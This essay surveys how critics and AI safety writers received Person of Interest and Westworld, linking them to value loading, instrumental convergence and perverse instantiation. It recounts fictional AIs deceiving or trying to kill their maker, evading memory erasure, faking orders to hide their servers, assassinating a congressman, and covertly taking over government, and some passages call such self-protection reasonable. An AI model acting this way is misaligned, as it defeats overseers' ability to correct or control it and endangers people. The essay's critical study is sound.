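# How Critics and AI Safety Commentators Received Jonathan Nolan's Person of Interest and Westworld

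## The two series and their reception by television critics

*Person of Interest* and *Westworld* are American television series about artificial minds. Jonathan Nolan, who co-wrote *The Dark Knight* and *Interstellar* with his brother Christopher, created *Person of Interest* for the broadcast network CBS, where it ran for five seasons from 2011 to 2016. He and his wife, Lisa Joy, created *Westworld* for the cable channel HBO, where it ran for four seasons from 2016 to 2022. Most critics paid little attention to *Person of Interest* while it aired, but those who return to it now tend to rate it highly for its treatment of AI. *Westworld* drew wide attention from the start but had lost much of its goodwill by the third season. The reviewers were mostly television critics and journalists, and none wrote as a specialist in AI safety, so their praise is for good storytelling about AI and is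 not a technical endorsement.

### The Machine and Samaritan

In *Person of Interest*, a reclusive billionaire programmer, Harold Finch, builds a surveillance AI called the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It uses camera footage, phone calls and databases to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, but the government classifies these as "irrelevant" and does nothing about them. Finch comes to find this unbearable and hires a former CIA agent, John Reese, to try to prevent these murders. The Machine gives the two men only a person's Social Security number, and they have to work out whether that person is about to commit a murder or be murdered.

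Some early viewers thought the bare number was a gimmick. In an October 2013 interview with Smithsonian magazine, *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, Nolan admitted that it was a handy way to start a drama, but he also had a reason for it. He wondered how anyone who built such a system could stop officials from using it against political rivals or sorting citizens by their opinions. The simplest answer he could find was a black box that takes in all the information and outputs only the result. He compared it to Gmail, whose users let a machine read their email on the promise that no human will.

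Finch also worries about the Machine itself. Abigail Nussbaum recounts in *This Is the Next World*, an October 2016 PopMatters essay, that each of his forty-odd earlier versions tried to deceive or kill him within hours of coming online. So he programs the Machine to delete its memories at the end of every day, and he teaches it to care about the people it watches. The Machine gets around the deletion by setting up a company, printing out its memory banks and having the staff type them back in, but it does largely learn to care about people.

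Finch fears what AI safety writers call a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. His lessons in compassion are an attempt at what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *value loading*, which means getting an AI to hold human values as final goals, pursued for their own sake. An AI that spares people only because a programmer has blocked the alternatives does not hold those values, and it may behave quite differently once it finds a way around the block. Finch's nightly deletion is a block of this kind.

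Midway through the third season, the show introduces Samaritan, a rival AI built by Finch's former classmate Arthur Claypool. Samaritan lacks the Machine's limits, so its operators can see everything it gathers and aim it at anyone they like. A private company, Decima Technologies, acquires it, and by the season's finale, in May 2014, Samaritan is watching the whole population and marking potential subversives as "deviants". Katharine Trendacosta, in Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television*, distinguished the two AIs by their aims. The Machine acts to prevent bodily harm, while Samaritan pursues order and will rig elections or hire assassins to get it. The last two seasons follow the war between them, which Finch ends with a virus that destroys both, though a new version of the Machine survives.

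### The park and its hosts

*Westworld* takes its setting from Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. Wealthy guests visit a Wild West theme park full of humanlike robots, called hosts, and do as they please with them, usually having sex with them or killing them. The hosts cannot kill guests and do not know that they live in a park. When a host "dies", technicians repair its body, erase its memories and send it back to repeat the same storyline.

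The erasure is incomplete. In a software update, Robert Ford, who helped invent the hosts, adds small gestures and traits that he calls reveries. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) cites a favorite song and a tic as examples. Each reverie draws on a memory that should no longer exist, and through them the hosts begin to recover their pasts. The two hosts who matter most to the plot are Dolores, a rancher's daughter, and Maeve, who runs the saloon.

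Dolores also hears a voice that guides her when she is in distress. Ford explains it with the theory of the bicameral mind, which the psychologist Julian Jaynes set out in a 1976 book. Jaynes held that early humans heard their own thoughts as the voices of gods, and became conscious in the modern sense only when they understood that the voices came from inside. Ford remarks that the theory works much better for AIs than for people, and *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry on *Westworld* suggests that this may be the show's only joke. At the end of the first season, Dolores recognizes the voice as her own and shoots Ford. Whether any of this makes sense as an account of consciousness became a separate dispute. Later seasons move outside the park, and in season three another AI, Rehoboam, steers human lives.

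### From surveillance drama to science fiction

CBS's *Person of Interest* was the fifth most watched show in the United States in 2012–13, but Semafor notes that it never got much critical recognition. Part of the reason was that CBS was known for police procedurals, in which the heroes solve a new case every week, and for its first season the show looked like another one. Deadshirt's *Stop Sleeping on Person of Interest*, written during the final season, describes the assumption that nothing from CBS could suit an internet audience that cared about computers. Nussbaum, a self-described science fiction snob, had expected "science-fiction-lite". The novelist Peter Watts, in an essay also titled *Person of Interest*, recalled giving up after a month, though he later admired the show's AI.

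*Person of Interest* first drew serious attention after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed in June 2013 how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting. The New Republic's *NSA Surveillance on TV* placed the show among the dramas that had already dealt with such spying. Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance* repeated *The New Yorker*'s observation that the first season had featured a young whistleblower much like Snowden, a year before Snowden became publicly known. According to infotel.ca (2014), Nolan told reporters in January 2014 that some observers had called the show far-fetched when it debuted, and that the producers had allowed themselves to gloat briefly.

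People who worked on surveillance also took the series seriously. Dave Maass, in *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, called it "the best possible kind of homework" for a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. His main reservation was about a "silly" storyline in which privacy activists turn to terrorism. Nussbaum raised a more fundamental objection in PopMatters. She argued that the writers never question the Machine's original purpose, and that they set the story in a country that would suffer constant terrorist attacks without it. In her view, the series cannot properly examine the case for mass surveillance because its premise already makes that case. Nolan had told Smithsonian magazine that he found it ridiculous to read the show as an apology for the surveillance state. In the same answer, though, he came close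 to Nussbaum's point by granting that the show presents such a device as a potential good "in the right hands".

By then the producers were shifting the discussion from surveillance to AI. Greg Plageman, who ran the show with Nolan, told Maass that after Snowden nobody asked whether the surveillance was science fiction anymore, and that AI was now the more interesting question. He compared the race to build it to the Manhattan Project. He said much the same in Robohub's *‘Person of Interest’ Season 4 will tackle big questions about AI* (2014), published the week of the fourth-season premiere. Nolan, however, said in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show* that the show had always been about AI, and that early on someone had asked whether the writers needed to mention a machine at all.

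The critics who wrote about the series as science fiction partly agree with Nolan. Trendacosta and Nussbaum both place the show's turning point in the first-season finale, well before Snowden. Finch has vanished, and Reese turns to a street camera and asks the Machine for help. Until then the surveillance footage between scenes had looked like decoration, but now, Nussbaum wrote, the audience learns that it has been seeing through the eyes of a character. Trendacosta, writing in the week of the final episode, said this scene turned a crime show with a clever device into "a great hard science fiction show". Nussbaum was nearly as enthusiastic, but thought the ending "more than a little pat", since it tries to contain the AI again when the whole series had shown that nobody could. Kate Aurthur of BuzzFeed had recognized the show's merits earlier than most. Semafor singles her out as a critic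 who took the series seriously and quotes her calling it "the most subversive show on television."

### Scores and audiences

Critics noticed *Westworld* from the start. Its first season was HBO's most watched first season, and WUSF (2022) counted 54 Emmy nominations over the whole run. *Person of Interest* received one nomination, for the sound mixing of its pilot.

The review site Rotten Tomatoes publishes both the share of favorable reviews for a season and the average mark out of ten.

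| Season | Favorable reviews | Average mark | Number of reviews | Average US audience (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Person of Interest* 1 (2011–12) | 63% | 6.7 | 38 | 14.34 |
| *Person of Interest* 2 (2012–13) | 100% | 8.0 | 8 | 16.07 |
| *Person of Interest* 3 (2013–14) | 100% | 7.7 | 11 | 14.05 |
| *Person of Interest* 4 (2014–15) | 100% | 8.3 | 12 | 12.22 |
| *Person of Interest* 5 (2016) | 100% | 8.7 | 14 | 6.14 |
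| *Westworld* 1 (2016) | 87% | 8.15 | 384 | 1.82 |
| *Westworld* 2 (2018) | 86% | 7.9 | 469 | 1.57 |
| *Westworld* 3 (2020) | 73% | 7.05 | 223 | 0.81 |
| *Westworld* 4 (2022) | 75% | 5.9 | 57 | 0.35 |

The audience figures for the two series are not comparable, because HBO's include only the first broadcast of each episode. With replays and streaming, *Westworld* drew about 12 million viewers in its first season and 4 million in its fourth, according to figures from *The Hollywood Reporter* cited in Looper's *Why HBO Made The Surprising Move To Cancel Westworld*.

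The perfect scores for *Person of Interest* are less impressive than they look. The first season's figure drew on 38 reviews and the second's on only eight, so most critics had stopped reviewing the show, and those who continued presumably liked it. The percentages for *Westworld* also make its reception look better than it was, because a lukewarm review can still count as favorable. The Mary Sue concluded from the percentages, which never fell below 73%, that viewers had deserted the series more than critics had. However, the average mark fell by more than two points between the first season and the last.

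Most complaints about *Westworld* were that people could not follow it. HBO's own head of programming, Casey Bloys, conceded that it was not for "casual viewers". Looper blamed the convoluted plot and the long gaps between seasons for the lost interest. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's critic admired the first season, including its difficulty, because it "trusted its viewers enough to make sense" and its many timelines resolved into a story that people could remember afterwards. Season two had traps within traps and no such resolution. By season three almost nothing of the original remained, and the critic thought that the greatest loss might be simplicity. Ben Travers of IndieWire objected that the characters in the third season no longer questioned the nature of their own reality, which had been the reason to care about them.

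### Reassessment

The renewed attention to *Person of Interest* owes a good deal to the AI boom. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the show was "having a moment", and Nolan said that people now talked to him about it more than about almost anything else he had made. Rafael Motamayor (2026), in *15 Years Ago Today*, marked the anniversary of the premiere by calling the show one of the best science fiction series of the 2010s and its thoughts on AI "prescient". Two weeks later the Spanish technology blogger Wicho (2026), in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, found its moral questions more relevant than they had been fifteen years before. John Winterson Richards (2019), in *Person of Interest*, had wondered whether posterity would find the series "laughably paranoid" or "chillingly prescient", and the later writers clearly favour the second view.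 However, anniversary articles tend to be favourable, and three admirers are too few to establish a consensus.

The AI boom cannot be the whole explanation either, because *Westworld* is also about AI and has benefited much less from the same news (although Motamayor still lists it among Nolan's "truly incredible" shows). Trendacosta and Nussbaum had also made the case for *Person of Interest* by the end of 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Their reasons concerned how the writers had constructed the show. The weekly cases that put critics off in 2011 gave newcomers an easy way in and let viewers take in the strange ideas one at a time. Trendacosta argued in Gizmodo that these cases also developed the show's argument about AI, because each rescue reminded the audience of the small human good that the Machine did, in contrast to the damage that Samaritan did to whole societies. *Westworld*, by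 contrast, brought its best idea, the awakening of the hosts, to a climax after ten episodes, and the writers then had three more seasons to fill.

Expectations must have affected the reception too. *Person of Interest* was a pleasant surprise because it started as a CBS procedural and turned into a serious drama about AI, while HBO needed *Westworld* to be a successor to *Game of Thrones*.

Unlike *Westworld*, *Person of Interest* also got to finish its story. Kieran Fisher (2026), in *Person Of Interest*, explains that CBS dropped it because the network had to share the profits with Warner Bros., which owned the show, and that fans generally think it ended at the right time. Nolan and Joy had planned a fifth and final season of *Westworld*, but HBO cancelled the series in November 2022 and removed it from its streaming service a month later. Wicho, who had lost track of *Person of Interest*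 years earlier when its broadcaster kept moving it around the schedule, found it on Netflix in the summer of 2026 and watched it to the end.

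## The case that Person of Interest portrays superintelligence well

Most critics who came to like *Person of Interest* admired its storytelling. A smaller group, several of them with technical or scientific training, have praised its portrayal of AI. They think the Machine and Samaritan behave roughly as powerful AIs might, and that this is rare on television.

### A mind unlike a human one

Peter Watts makes the fullest case, though he had little fondness for the show as drama. He went back to it after actors, civil servants and scientists kept telling him it had become good. In April 2015 he was still complaining about the clumsy exposition and the victim-of-the-week format, but he thought it perhaps the most "consistently well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had come across, because it "doesn't pretend that smart equals human". He cared about the subject,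 and his own novel *Blindsight* is about intelligent beings with no inner life.

The scene that hooked Watts follows Reese's plea to the street camera. A pay phone rings, and Reese hears a modem beep, then apparently random words, among them "uncertainty", "romeo" and "family". Each word is in a different voice because the Machine has spliced its message together from other people's speech, and Reese must decipher it afterwards. Watts had been dreading another HAL 9000, the soft-spoken computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the scene persuaded him that the Machine might be awake without being anything like a person.

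The Machine becomes less strange as the series goes on. Reason's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* describes it as feeling "increasingly human affection" for the heroes. In the final season, which aired after Watts wrote, it adopts the voice of Root, the hacker who worships it, after she dies. Nussbaum thought the Machine remained fundamentally alien to the end but that the writers had become wary of admitting it. Watts's praise therefore fits the first four seasons better than the fifth.

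His other examples concern what an AI will do to achieve a goal. Finch's failed prototypes tried to trick or kill him, which Watts attributes to their objectives, not to hatred of their maker. AI safety writers call the underlying idea *instrumental convergence*: the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for very different goals. A programmer who can shut a system down is an obstacle to almost any goal it might have.

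Finch's Machine has the same tendency. At the end of the second season, the heroes reach the government facility that houses it and find an empty hall. Gizmodo's *The best hour of science fiction television I’ve watched in forever* (2013) explains that the Machine has faked emails, phone calls and removal requests so that people would ship its servers to hidden locations. Watts especially enjoyed its deception of FedEx. The Machine then goes on helping people, so it shows better than a murderous computer would that a benevolent AI also has reason to protect itself, since it can do no good once it is switched off.

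The nightly erasure makes some sense as a safety measure, because a system that forgets everything at midnight will struggle to carry out a long plan. The Machine has good reason to get around it, and does. But Watts found it "surprisingly tragic" that the program dies every night, and Nolan seems to have wanted that response. He said in Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* (2013) that Finch had made a life and then turned it back into a machine "by preventing it from growing".

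Watts's last example is the Machine's decision, in the third season, that the best way to protect human life is to assassinate a US congressman whose support will help bring Samaritan online. This resembles what Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, fulfilling an instruction to the letter in a way its author never wanted. Bostrom's own illustration is an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyzes their facial muscles into a grin. The congressman is a less clear case. The Machine may have misread its instructions, but it may also have been right, since plenty of people would defend killing one person to save many, and a great many people die after Finch's team refuses and Samaritan comes online.

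Others with technical knowledge agreed with Watts more briefly. Annalee Newitz's Ars Technica review of the finale, *Person of Interest left us with a fascinating new way of looking at AI* (2016), called the show "mostly clueful" about how networked devices work, when its competition included *CSI: Cyber*. Newitz also took the ending to mean that nobody can get rid of surveillance and machine learning now that they exist, nearly the opposite of Nussbaum's reading. The programmer Simon Willison (2016), in *Tell me when to quit*, called the series "by far the smartest fictional depiction of artificial intelligence I've seen anywhere". He was answering a stranger's question about which seasons of television shows to skip, and he gave no reasons.

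### Teaching the Machine what people are worth

Finch's attempt to give the Machine good values has attracted the closest comparison with AI safety theory. A 2016 post on the blog Cathy Leaves compares the series with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that it is nearly impossible to word an instruction that a superintelligence could not carry out disastrously. Giving the AI morals seems to be the solution, but the blogger asks, "how do you even programme morals?" This is the problem of value loading, and Finch's answer is to raise the Machine like a child.

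The best-known lesson comes in "If-Then-Else", an episode from January 2015. In flashbacks, Finch teaches the Machine to play chess and then tells it he does not enjoy the game. He explains that chess comes from a brutal age when everyone believed that some people were worth more than others. He says that people are not pieces, and that anyone who looks on the world as a game of chess "deserves to lose".

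In the present, Samaritan's gunmen have trapped Finch, Reese, Root and their ally Fusco, a police detective. The picture freezes while the Machine looks for a way out. It simulates a plan and, when the plan ends in disaster, goes back to an earlier choice and tries another branch. Nussbaum, who has a background in computer science, was delighted to recognize this as a decision tree.

Chess programs search in a similar way. They list the available moves, then the possible replies, and so on for as many turns as they can. They score each resulting position and play the move that leads to the best one they can force. This procedure doesn't determine what the score should count. A chess program typically values a queen at about nine pawns and will give up a pawn to save it. The Machine could run the same search extremely well with people as the pieces. Finch's lesson is about the scoring, which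 is the part value loading has to get right.

It is hard to say whether the Machine has learned the lesson. The others escape, but Samaritan's agents shoot Shaw, a former government assassin who has come to rescue them. Nussbaum takes the loss to be part of the plan the Machine chose. If so, the Machine has done something very like giving up a piece. But the Cathy Leaves blogger, in *Person of Interest - And how will I remember you?* (2016), thinks the Machine never foresaw Shaw's willingness to sacrifice herself.

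Crooks and Liars' *A Machine's Gotta Have A Code* (2015) offers a way to reconcile the two scenes. On this account, Finch's values limit which plans the Machine will adopt. It could have saved the team by abandoning their mission to stop a stock market crash, or by telling them to use grenades on everyone, including bystanders, but it accepts worse odds instead. The post also notes that the Machine knows some of its agents would balk at the grenades. If that is why it rejects the grenade plan, the scruples belong to the agents rather than the Machine, which is much less comforting.

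Later episodes make the Machine's education look less complete. When Finch's team restores the Machine after Samaritan nearly destroys it, its memories have lost their context, so it concludes that its guardians have committed atrocious acts and must not be trusted. Finch has to explain that people can change. In another episode, the Machine lets a radio host go public with his discovery, though it predicts that Samaritan will have him killed for it. Finch assumes the Machine is malfunctioning, but Root replies that respecting human life includes respecting a person's choice to risk it. Neither can prove the other wrong, and a real designer might also struggle to tell a wiser AI from one whose values had drifted.

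Even so, Finch's patient, decent teaching may make value loading look too easy. A superintelligence could understand every word of the chess speech, and predict exactly what Finch would want in any situation, without caring what he wants. A child who takes such a speech to heart already cares about other people to some extent. Finch would have had to give the Machine that initial concern for others. The writers convey the difficulty through the forty-odd prototypes that failed, but they never explain how he succeeded with the last one.

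### A takeover that nobody notices

io9's *Forget Skynet*, published in January 2015, argued that the series had broken new ground with Samaritan, an AI that takes over without most people knowing. Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, reveals itself by starting a nuclear war. Nolan told io9 that he preferred to ask, "What if it already happened?" He reasoned that people, having learned not to see the hand of a god in the weather, would now be slow to suspect an invisible hand behind markets and politics, even if there was one.

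In the fourth season, Samaritan puts surveillance software on schoolchildren's computers and buys and sells newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists. It rearranges the government of a small town to conceal a factory that makes brain implants. Nussbaum observes that a few minor characters sense a change they cannot describe, while most people carry on, perhaps a little happier than before.

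The government loses control almost as quietly. io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* describes a dispute between Samaritan's representative and the official known as Control, who relies on its intelligence to hunt terrorists. When she asks to see what is on a hard drive her team seized, the representative turns Samaritan off, and her agency immediately loses all its intelligence. She and her boss soon give in. This is one of the more convincing scenes in the series, since the agency depends on Samaritan too heavily to hold out, and Samaritan does not need to outwit or threaten anyone.

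The Cathy Leaves blogger found Samaritan more frightening for this reason than A.L.I.E., an AI in *The 100* that is told to make life better and decides to destroy humanity. Samaritan's task is to keep the United States secure, and many people willingly give up their freedom in exchange. Samaritan also hunts the Machine because it sees a rival as a threat to its own existence, which is another example of instrumental convergence.

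But Samaritan is often unsubtle. In an episode from December 2014, it eliminates crime in New York for a day, fills the next day with bloodshed and then tries to crash the world economy. Nolan conceded to io9 that it could be "somewhat overt". Speaking through a young boy, Samaritan also calls itself a god and complains that people are greedy and destructive and need a firm hand. The reviewer in Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest* recognized the opinions of most would-be world rulers in classic science fiction, and winced at the child. An AI that aims for order has no obvious use for worship, so here the writers do what Watts praised them for avoiding. It makes more sense that Samaritan doesn't exterminate people because it needs the information they generate.

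### The Untold AI ranking

In *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about technology in science fiction, tried to quantify the comparison with AI research. The project grew out of a workshop he ran at a retreat in Norway. He wanted to know which AI stories were missing from film and television. His survey has 119 entries, drawn from the workshop, a Wikipedia list and a keyword search of IMDb. Most series have a single entry, but he counted eight episodes of *Black Mirror* separately.

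For each entry, Noessel wrote down the "takeaways", the conclusions about real AI that an audience might reasonably draw, such as "AI will seek to subjugate us". He then read manifestos and open letters from groups concerned with the future of AI and condensed them into about fifty imperatives, such as aligning an AI's goals with human ones. Finally, he linked each takeaway to the imperatives it illustrated, matching the one about subjugation, for instance, to the demand for aligned goals. When he first published the results, 22 imperatives had a match and 27 had none. The unmatched ones, including clear explanations for an AI's decisions and laws on liability, were his untold stories.

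Noessel used the same data to rank the titles. A title earned one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each "pointless and distracting myth". He then multiplied the sum by the title's percentage on Rotten Tomatoes. A film with ten matches, no myths and a 90% rating would score 10 × 0.9 = 9. With one myth, it would score (10 − 5) × 0.9 = 4.5, half as much.

| Place | Title | What Noessel credited it with showing |
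|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Person of Interest* | Perverse instantiation, instrumental convergence and at least seven other issues |
| 2 | *Alien* | AIs that serve a company and disregard the crew's welfare |
| 3 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | An AI that holds to its goals |
| 4 | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | A useful AI that turns violent |
| 5 | *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* | The power of whoever controls the algorithms |
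| 6 | *Ex Machina* | An AI that talks its way out of confinement |
| 7 | "Autofac" (*Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*) | A sales system that follows its goal to ruin |
| 8 | *The Terminator* | The need to be able to shut an AI off |
| 9 | *Metropolis* | A robot that the rich use against the poor |
| 10 | *Prometheus* | An AI to whose goals people are immaterial |

According to Noessel, *Person of Interest* won comfortably and avoided every myth. He credits it with addressing, among other issues, "mind crimes", meaning harm to conscious beings that exist only as simulations inside a computer. The series may go further into this than its writers intended. Near the end, Root claims that the Machine models people so well that they live on inside it. If she is right, each failed plan in "If-Then-Else" may have killed a set of simulated people who were as real to themselves as the originals were.

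Noessel's method is rough. He called the matching unscientific and based on his own "interpretive skills", and he mentions no second rater. He also admitted that he had covered long-running series only at a very high level. In his summary of *Person of Interest*, he describes Samaritan as controlled by the US government, but much of the fourth season is about the government finding out that it does not control the system.

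The show's length also matters, because a series of 103 episodes has many more chances to earn points than a two-hour film. Noessel saw the length as a handicap, since it also meant more chances to slip up. That would be true if he had scored every episode, but a high-level summary can easily omit a bad scene, and his apparently omitted Samaritan's speech about being a god. Length cannot be the whole explanation, however, because *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and both versions of *Battlestar Galactica* were in the survey and missed the top ten.

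Multiplying by the Rotten Tomatoes percentage mixes accuracy with popularity among critics. A film with ten matches, no myths and a rating of 45% would also score 4.5, so bad reviews can lower a score as much as a myth does. *Person of Interest* benefited from this rule because its five seasons average about 93%, but four of them have perfect scores based on very few reviews. Using only the first season's percentage would have lowered its total by about a third.

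A larger problem is that a show earns points for raising a subject, whether or not it handles the subject plausibly. *Person of Interest*'s first place is decent evidence that it covers more of what worried AI researchers than other screen fiction does, but much weaker evidence that a real superintelligence would behave like the Machine.

Noessel lists stories about AI that he thinks should disappear, and the one he calls the worst, "AI will learn to value life," sounds like Finch's. In such stories, including the film *Chappie*, an AI comes to love people because they are so lovable. Noessel insists that designers will have to build good goals in from the start. His criticism mostly doesn't apply to the Machine, which does learn to value life, but only after Finch sets out to instill that value and destroys the versions that turn on him. Samaritan also watches people through the nation's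 cameras and never warms to them, so exposure to humanity is plainly not enough. However, Noessel's designers would have to know how to build good goals in, and the series never shows how Finch does it.

### Comment from AI researchers

AI safety researchers have published very little about the series. The main exception is Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* was an early argument for what became known as instrumental convergence. He discussed the future of AI with Nolan and Plageman for a feature on the season three DVD. In *Person of Interest DVD*, a short note announcing the release, Omohundro (2014) wrote that the show "beautifully explores a number of important ethical issues" to do with privacy, security and AI. He did not discuss whether the Machine and Samaritan behave realistically, though few people were better qualified to judge.

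Academic writers on AI risk have tended to take their examples from films. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains about killer robots and recommends *2001* and *Ex Machina* as subtler. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) cites *The Terminator*, *Colossus*, *I, Robot* and *Her* in its discussion of fictional failures. Neither discussion includes *Person of Interest*, though it would have suited both. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI safety, has a post about a single episode of another CBS drama, *Elementary*, titled *TV’s “Elementary” Tackles Friendly AI and X-Risk*. *Person of Interest* spent years on the same subject but seems to have drawn only scattered comments there.

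## Whether Westworld's story of consciousness helps or distorts

In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan is dangerous whether or not it feels anything, so Finch's team never needs to know whether it does. The question is unavoidable in *Westworld*, because the hosts appear to become conscious and then revolt. Some commentators credit this story with drawing attention to real problems with AI. The argument against the story is that it ties danger to awakening and revenge, when an AI can do harm without either. This argument rests mostly on general statements about AI, few of which mention the series.

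### Safety flaws and suffering robots

Two days after the first season ended, Ariel Conn (2016), in *Westworld Op-Ed*, described several features of the park that she thought reflected real safety concerns. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, so hers is one of the few responses to either series from an AI safety organization. She noted that one man can change the hosts' software without anyone checking his work, that the hosts show signs of remembering their mistreatment, and that, according to one character, a single line of code keeps them from harming humans.

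Relying on a lone programmer and a lone safeguard would be dangerous even if the hosts felt nothing. Engineers usually add backups to a lone safeguard. If one safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts, adding a second that fails independently cuts the rate to once in ten thousand. But a second line of code would have given the park little protection, because Ford could have changed that one too.

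The blogger SelfAwarePatterns generally considers the dangers of AI overblown, but in *Westworld and the dangers of artificial people* he granted in 2022 that the series depicted a real one. In his view, the park's engineers needed to build only a façade of humanity, but they built "a race of slaves" smarter and stronger than their owners. He told a commenter that this could happen only if people gave machines motives at odds with their jobs, and asked why anyone would give a minesweeping robot a desire to survive. Instrumental convergence suggests that nobody would have to, because a robot that aims to clear as many mines as possible already has a reason not to let the first one destroy it.

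Conn also interviewed David Chalmers, the philosopher best known for the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with any experience at all. Chalmers said of the hosts, "Obviously, they're sentient," because they reason about their situation and the show presents them as feeling pain. He suggested asking instead what they lack. The most likely answers are free will and memory. But many people live in routines they cannot break, and some have severe memory loss, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to rape or kill them.

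In *Westworld and Consciousness* (2016), the neurologist Steven Novella argued that the guests aren't excused by the fact that technicians can program the hosts, either. One host learns that her behavior can be programmed and still insists that she makes her own decisions. Novella thought people were in much the same position. After surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, one half can act on a picture that the other never saw. When asked why they acted that way, the patient gives a plausible but wrong explanation and believes it. If people can be this mistaken about their own motives and still be conscious, a host can be too.

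Chalmers judged fictional characters by how the writers present them, a method that can't settle whether a real robot is conscious. Tony Prescott, a neuroscientist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, offered World Economic Forum readers an argument that doesn't depend on the answer. In *The ethical issues we'll have to face* (2016), he expected people to see lifelike robots as suffering whatever experts told them, so society might have to treat violence against robots as wrong even if the suffering was imaginary. BMJ's *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* (2020) discussed whether the law should enforce such duties.

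The psychologist Paul Bloom and the writer Sam Harris praised the series most strongly. *It's Westworld. What's Wrong With Cruelty to Robots?* (Bloom and Harris, 2018) called it "a powerful work of philosophy" because viewers who watch the hosts' torments know in their gut that cruelty to conscious robots is wrong. But the viewers are watching human actors, and they can't tell by instinct whether a robot is conscious or just a good imitation. Bloom himself said in an interview that Kotaku Australia quoted that robots like the hosts might be no more conscious than his iPhone, while a machine without a face or a body like ours might be fully conscious. If so, *Westworld* teaches its audience to sympathize with machines because they look human, not because they are conscious. The series makes a good case that suffering would matter in a machine, but it doesn't help people recognize it.

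### Danger without an awakening

The Future of Life Institute, which published Conn's article, takes a different view in another piece. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the usual story of a robot uprising as a combination of up to three mistakes: worrying about consciousness, about evil and about robots. It calls consciousness an interesting mystery but "irrelevant to AI risk", because a driverless car can injure someone whether or not it feels anything, and a heat-seeking missile is dangerous even though it has no sense of purpose. It argues that the risk depends on how capably a system pursues its goals and whether those goals match ours. A system could therefore harm people without malice, just as people who build a dam will flood an anthill in the way without hating ants.

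*Westworld* comes close to making all three mistakes, though the hosts have a far better motive than plain evil. Conn wrote that many of the show's safety and ethics issues hinge on whether the robots are conscious. This is true of the ethics, which the list of myths does not discuss, but it contradicts the list on safety. Her own examples, the unchecked programmer and the single line of code, support the list, and by the end of the article she seems to agree with it. She warns that mistreatment could produce either unconscious robots that learn the wrong lessons or conscious ones that fight back, and both would endanger people.

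On closer inspection, even the uprising owes less to the hosts' awakening than it seems to. In a December 2016 review, The New Atlantis pointed out that the plot against humans is a story written by Ford, who is still using the hosts for his own ends. Reason similarly argued that Ford and his late partner, Arnold, had deliberately given the hosts the capacity to suffer, and that the guests' cruelty had not awakened it. On this reading, the finale resembles one of the two dangers that the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* considers most likely, in which someone programs an AI to do something devastating. (The other is an AI that pursues a beneficial goal by destructive means.)

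However, viewers have to look past much of the drama to see it this way. The New Republic's critic thought the show was saying that memory, including the memory of torture and death, lifts the androids out of servility. Most of the audience probably remembers something closer to that. The New Atlantis reviewer also recognized the old cliché that people will know they have created a humanlike mind when it tries to kill them, found it "a little too pat", and asked why an act of self-sacrifice would not do just as well. A host might only be following its program whether it gave up its life for another or shot its maker.

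Chris Noessel's *Untold AI* is less critical of *Westworld* than its label "pure fiction" suggests. Noessel gave that label to twelve of his takeaways because they matched none of the concerns in the manifestos he had read. One was that AIs will be "special" citizens, a separate class with restricted rights or abilities, which he illustrated with a picture of Dolores and her fellow host Teddy. He thought the questions this raised about personhood were good and even important, but he set them aside because general AI was still a long way off. He was much harsher about stories in which an AI spontaneously develops sentience or emotions, the tenth most common takeaway in his survey. He called that "a stupid trope", but he illustrated it with the film *Stealth*, not *Westworld*.

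In Science Friday's *Consciousness At The Center Of 'Westworld's' Maze* (2018), a discussion of the series, Texas A&M roboticist Robin Murphy objected to the idea of spontaneous awakening. She said that programmers set explicit limits on how much initiative a system may take, and that nobody knew how to write code from which self-awareness would suddenly emerge. Most roboticists, she said, wanted to build machines that would assist people or do things people could not, rather than replicas of people. Murphy liked the show, but she worried more about the growing trade in realistic sex robots than about legal protection for intelligent ones. Discover's *No 'Westworld' Can Contain the Real Rise of AI* made a similar complaint about priorities, arguing that real AI was already changing jobs and whole economies though it was neither sentient nor rebellious.

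Murphy's point about code is weaker now that developers train large AI models on data instead of writing out each behavior. A trained model can acquire an ability that nobody knew how to program. This removes one reason for ruling out a sudden awakening, though it doesn't make one likely.

### Mark Riedl's unfeeling host

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, made the best argument for taking the hosts' revolt seriously, although he did not think such robots would feel anything. He told Conn that people and animals feel pain as a warning to avoid something. The nearest equivalent in AI is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a positive or negative reward for each, and adjusts its behavior to increase its reward. Riedl compared a negative reward to losing points in a computer game. Designers could make a robot scream when it lost points, to convey its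 internal state in a way people would instantly understand, but the pain would be an illusion.

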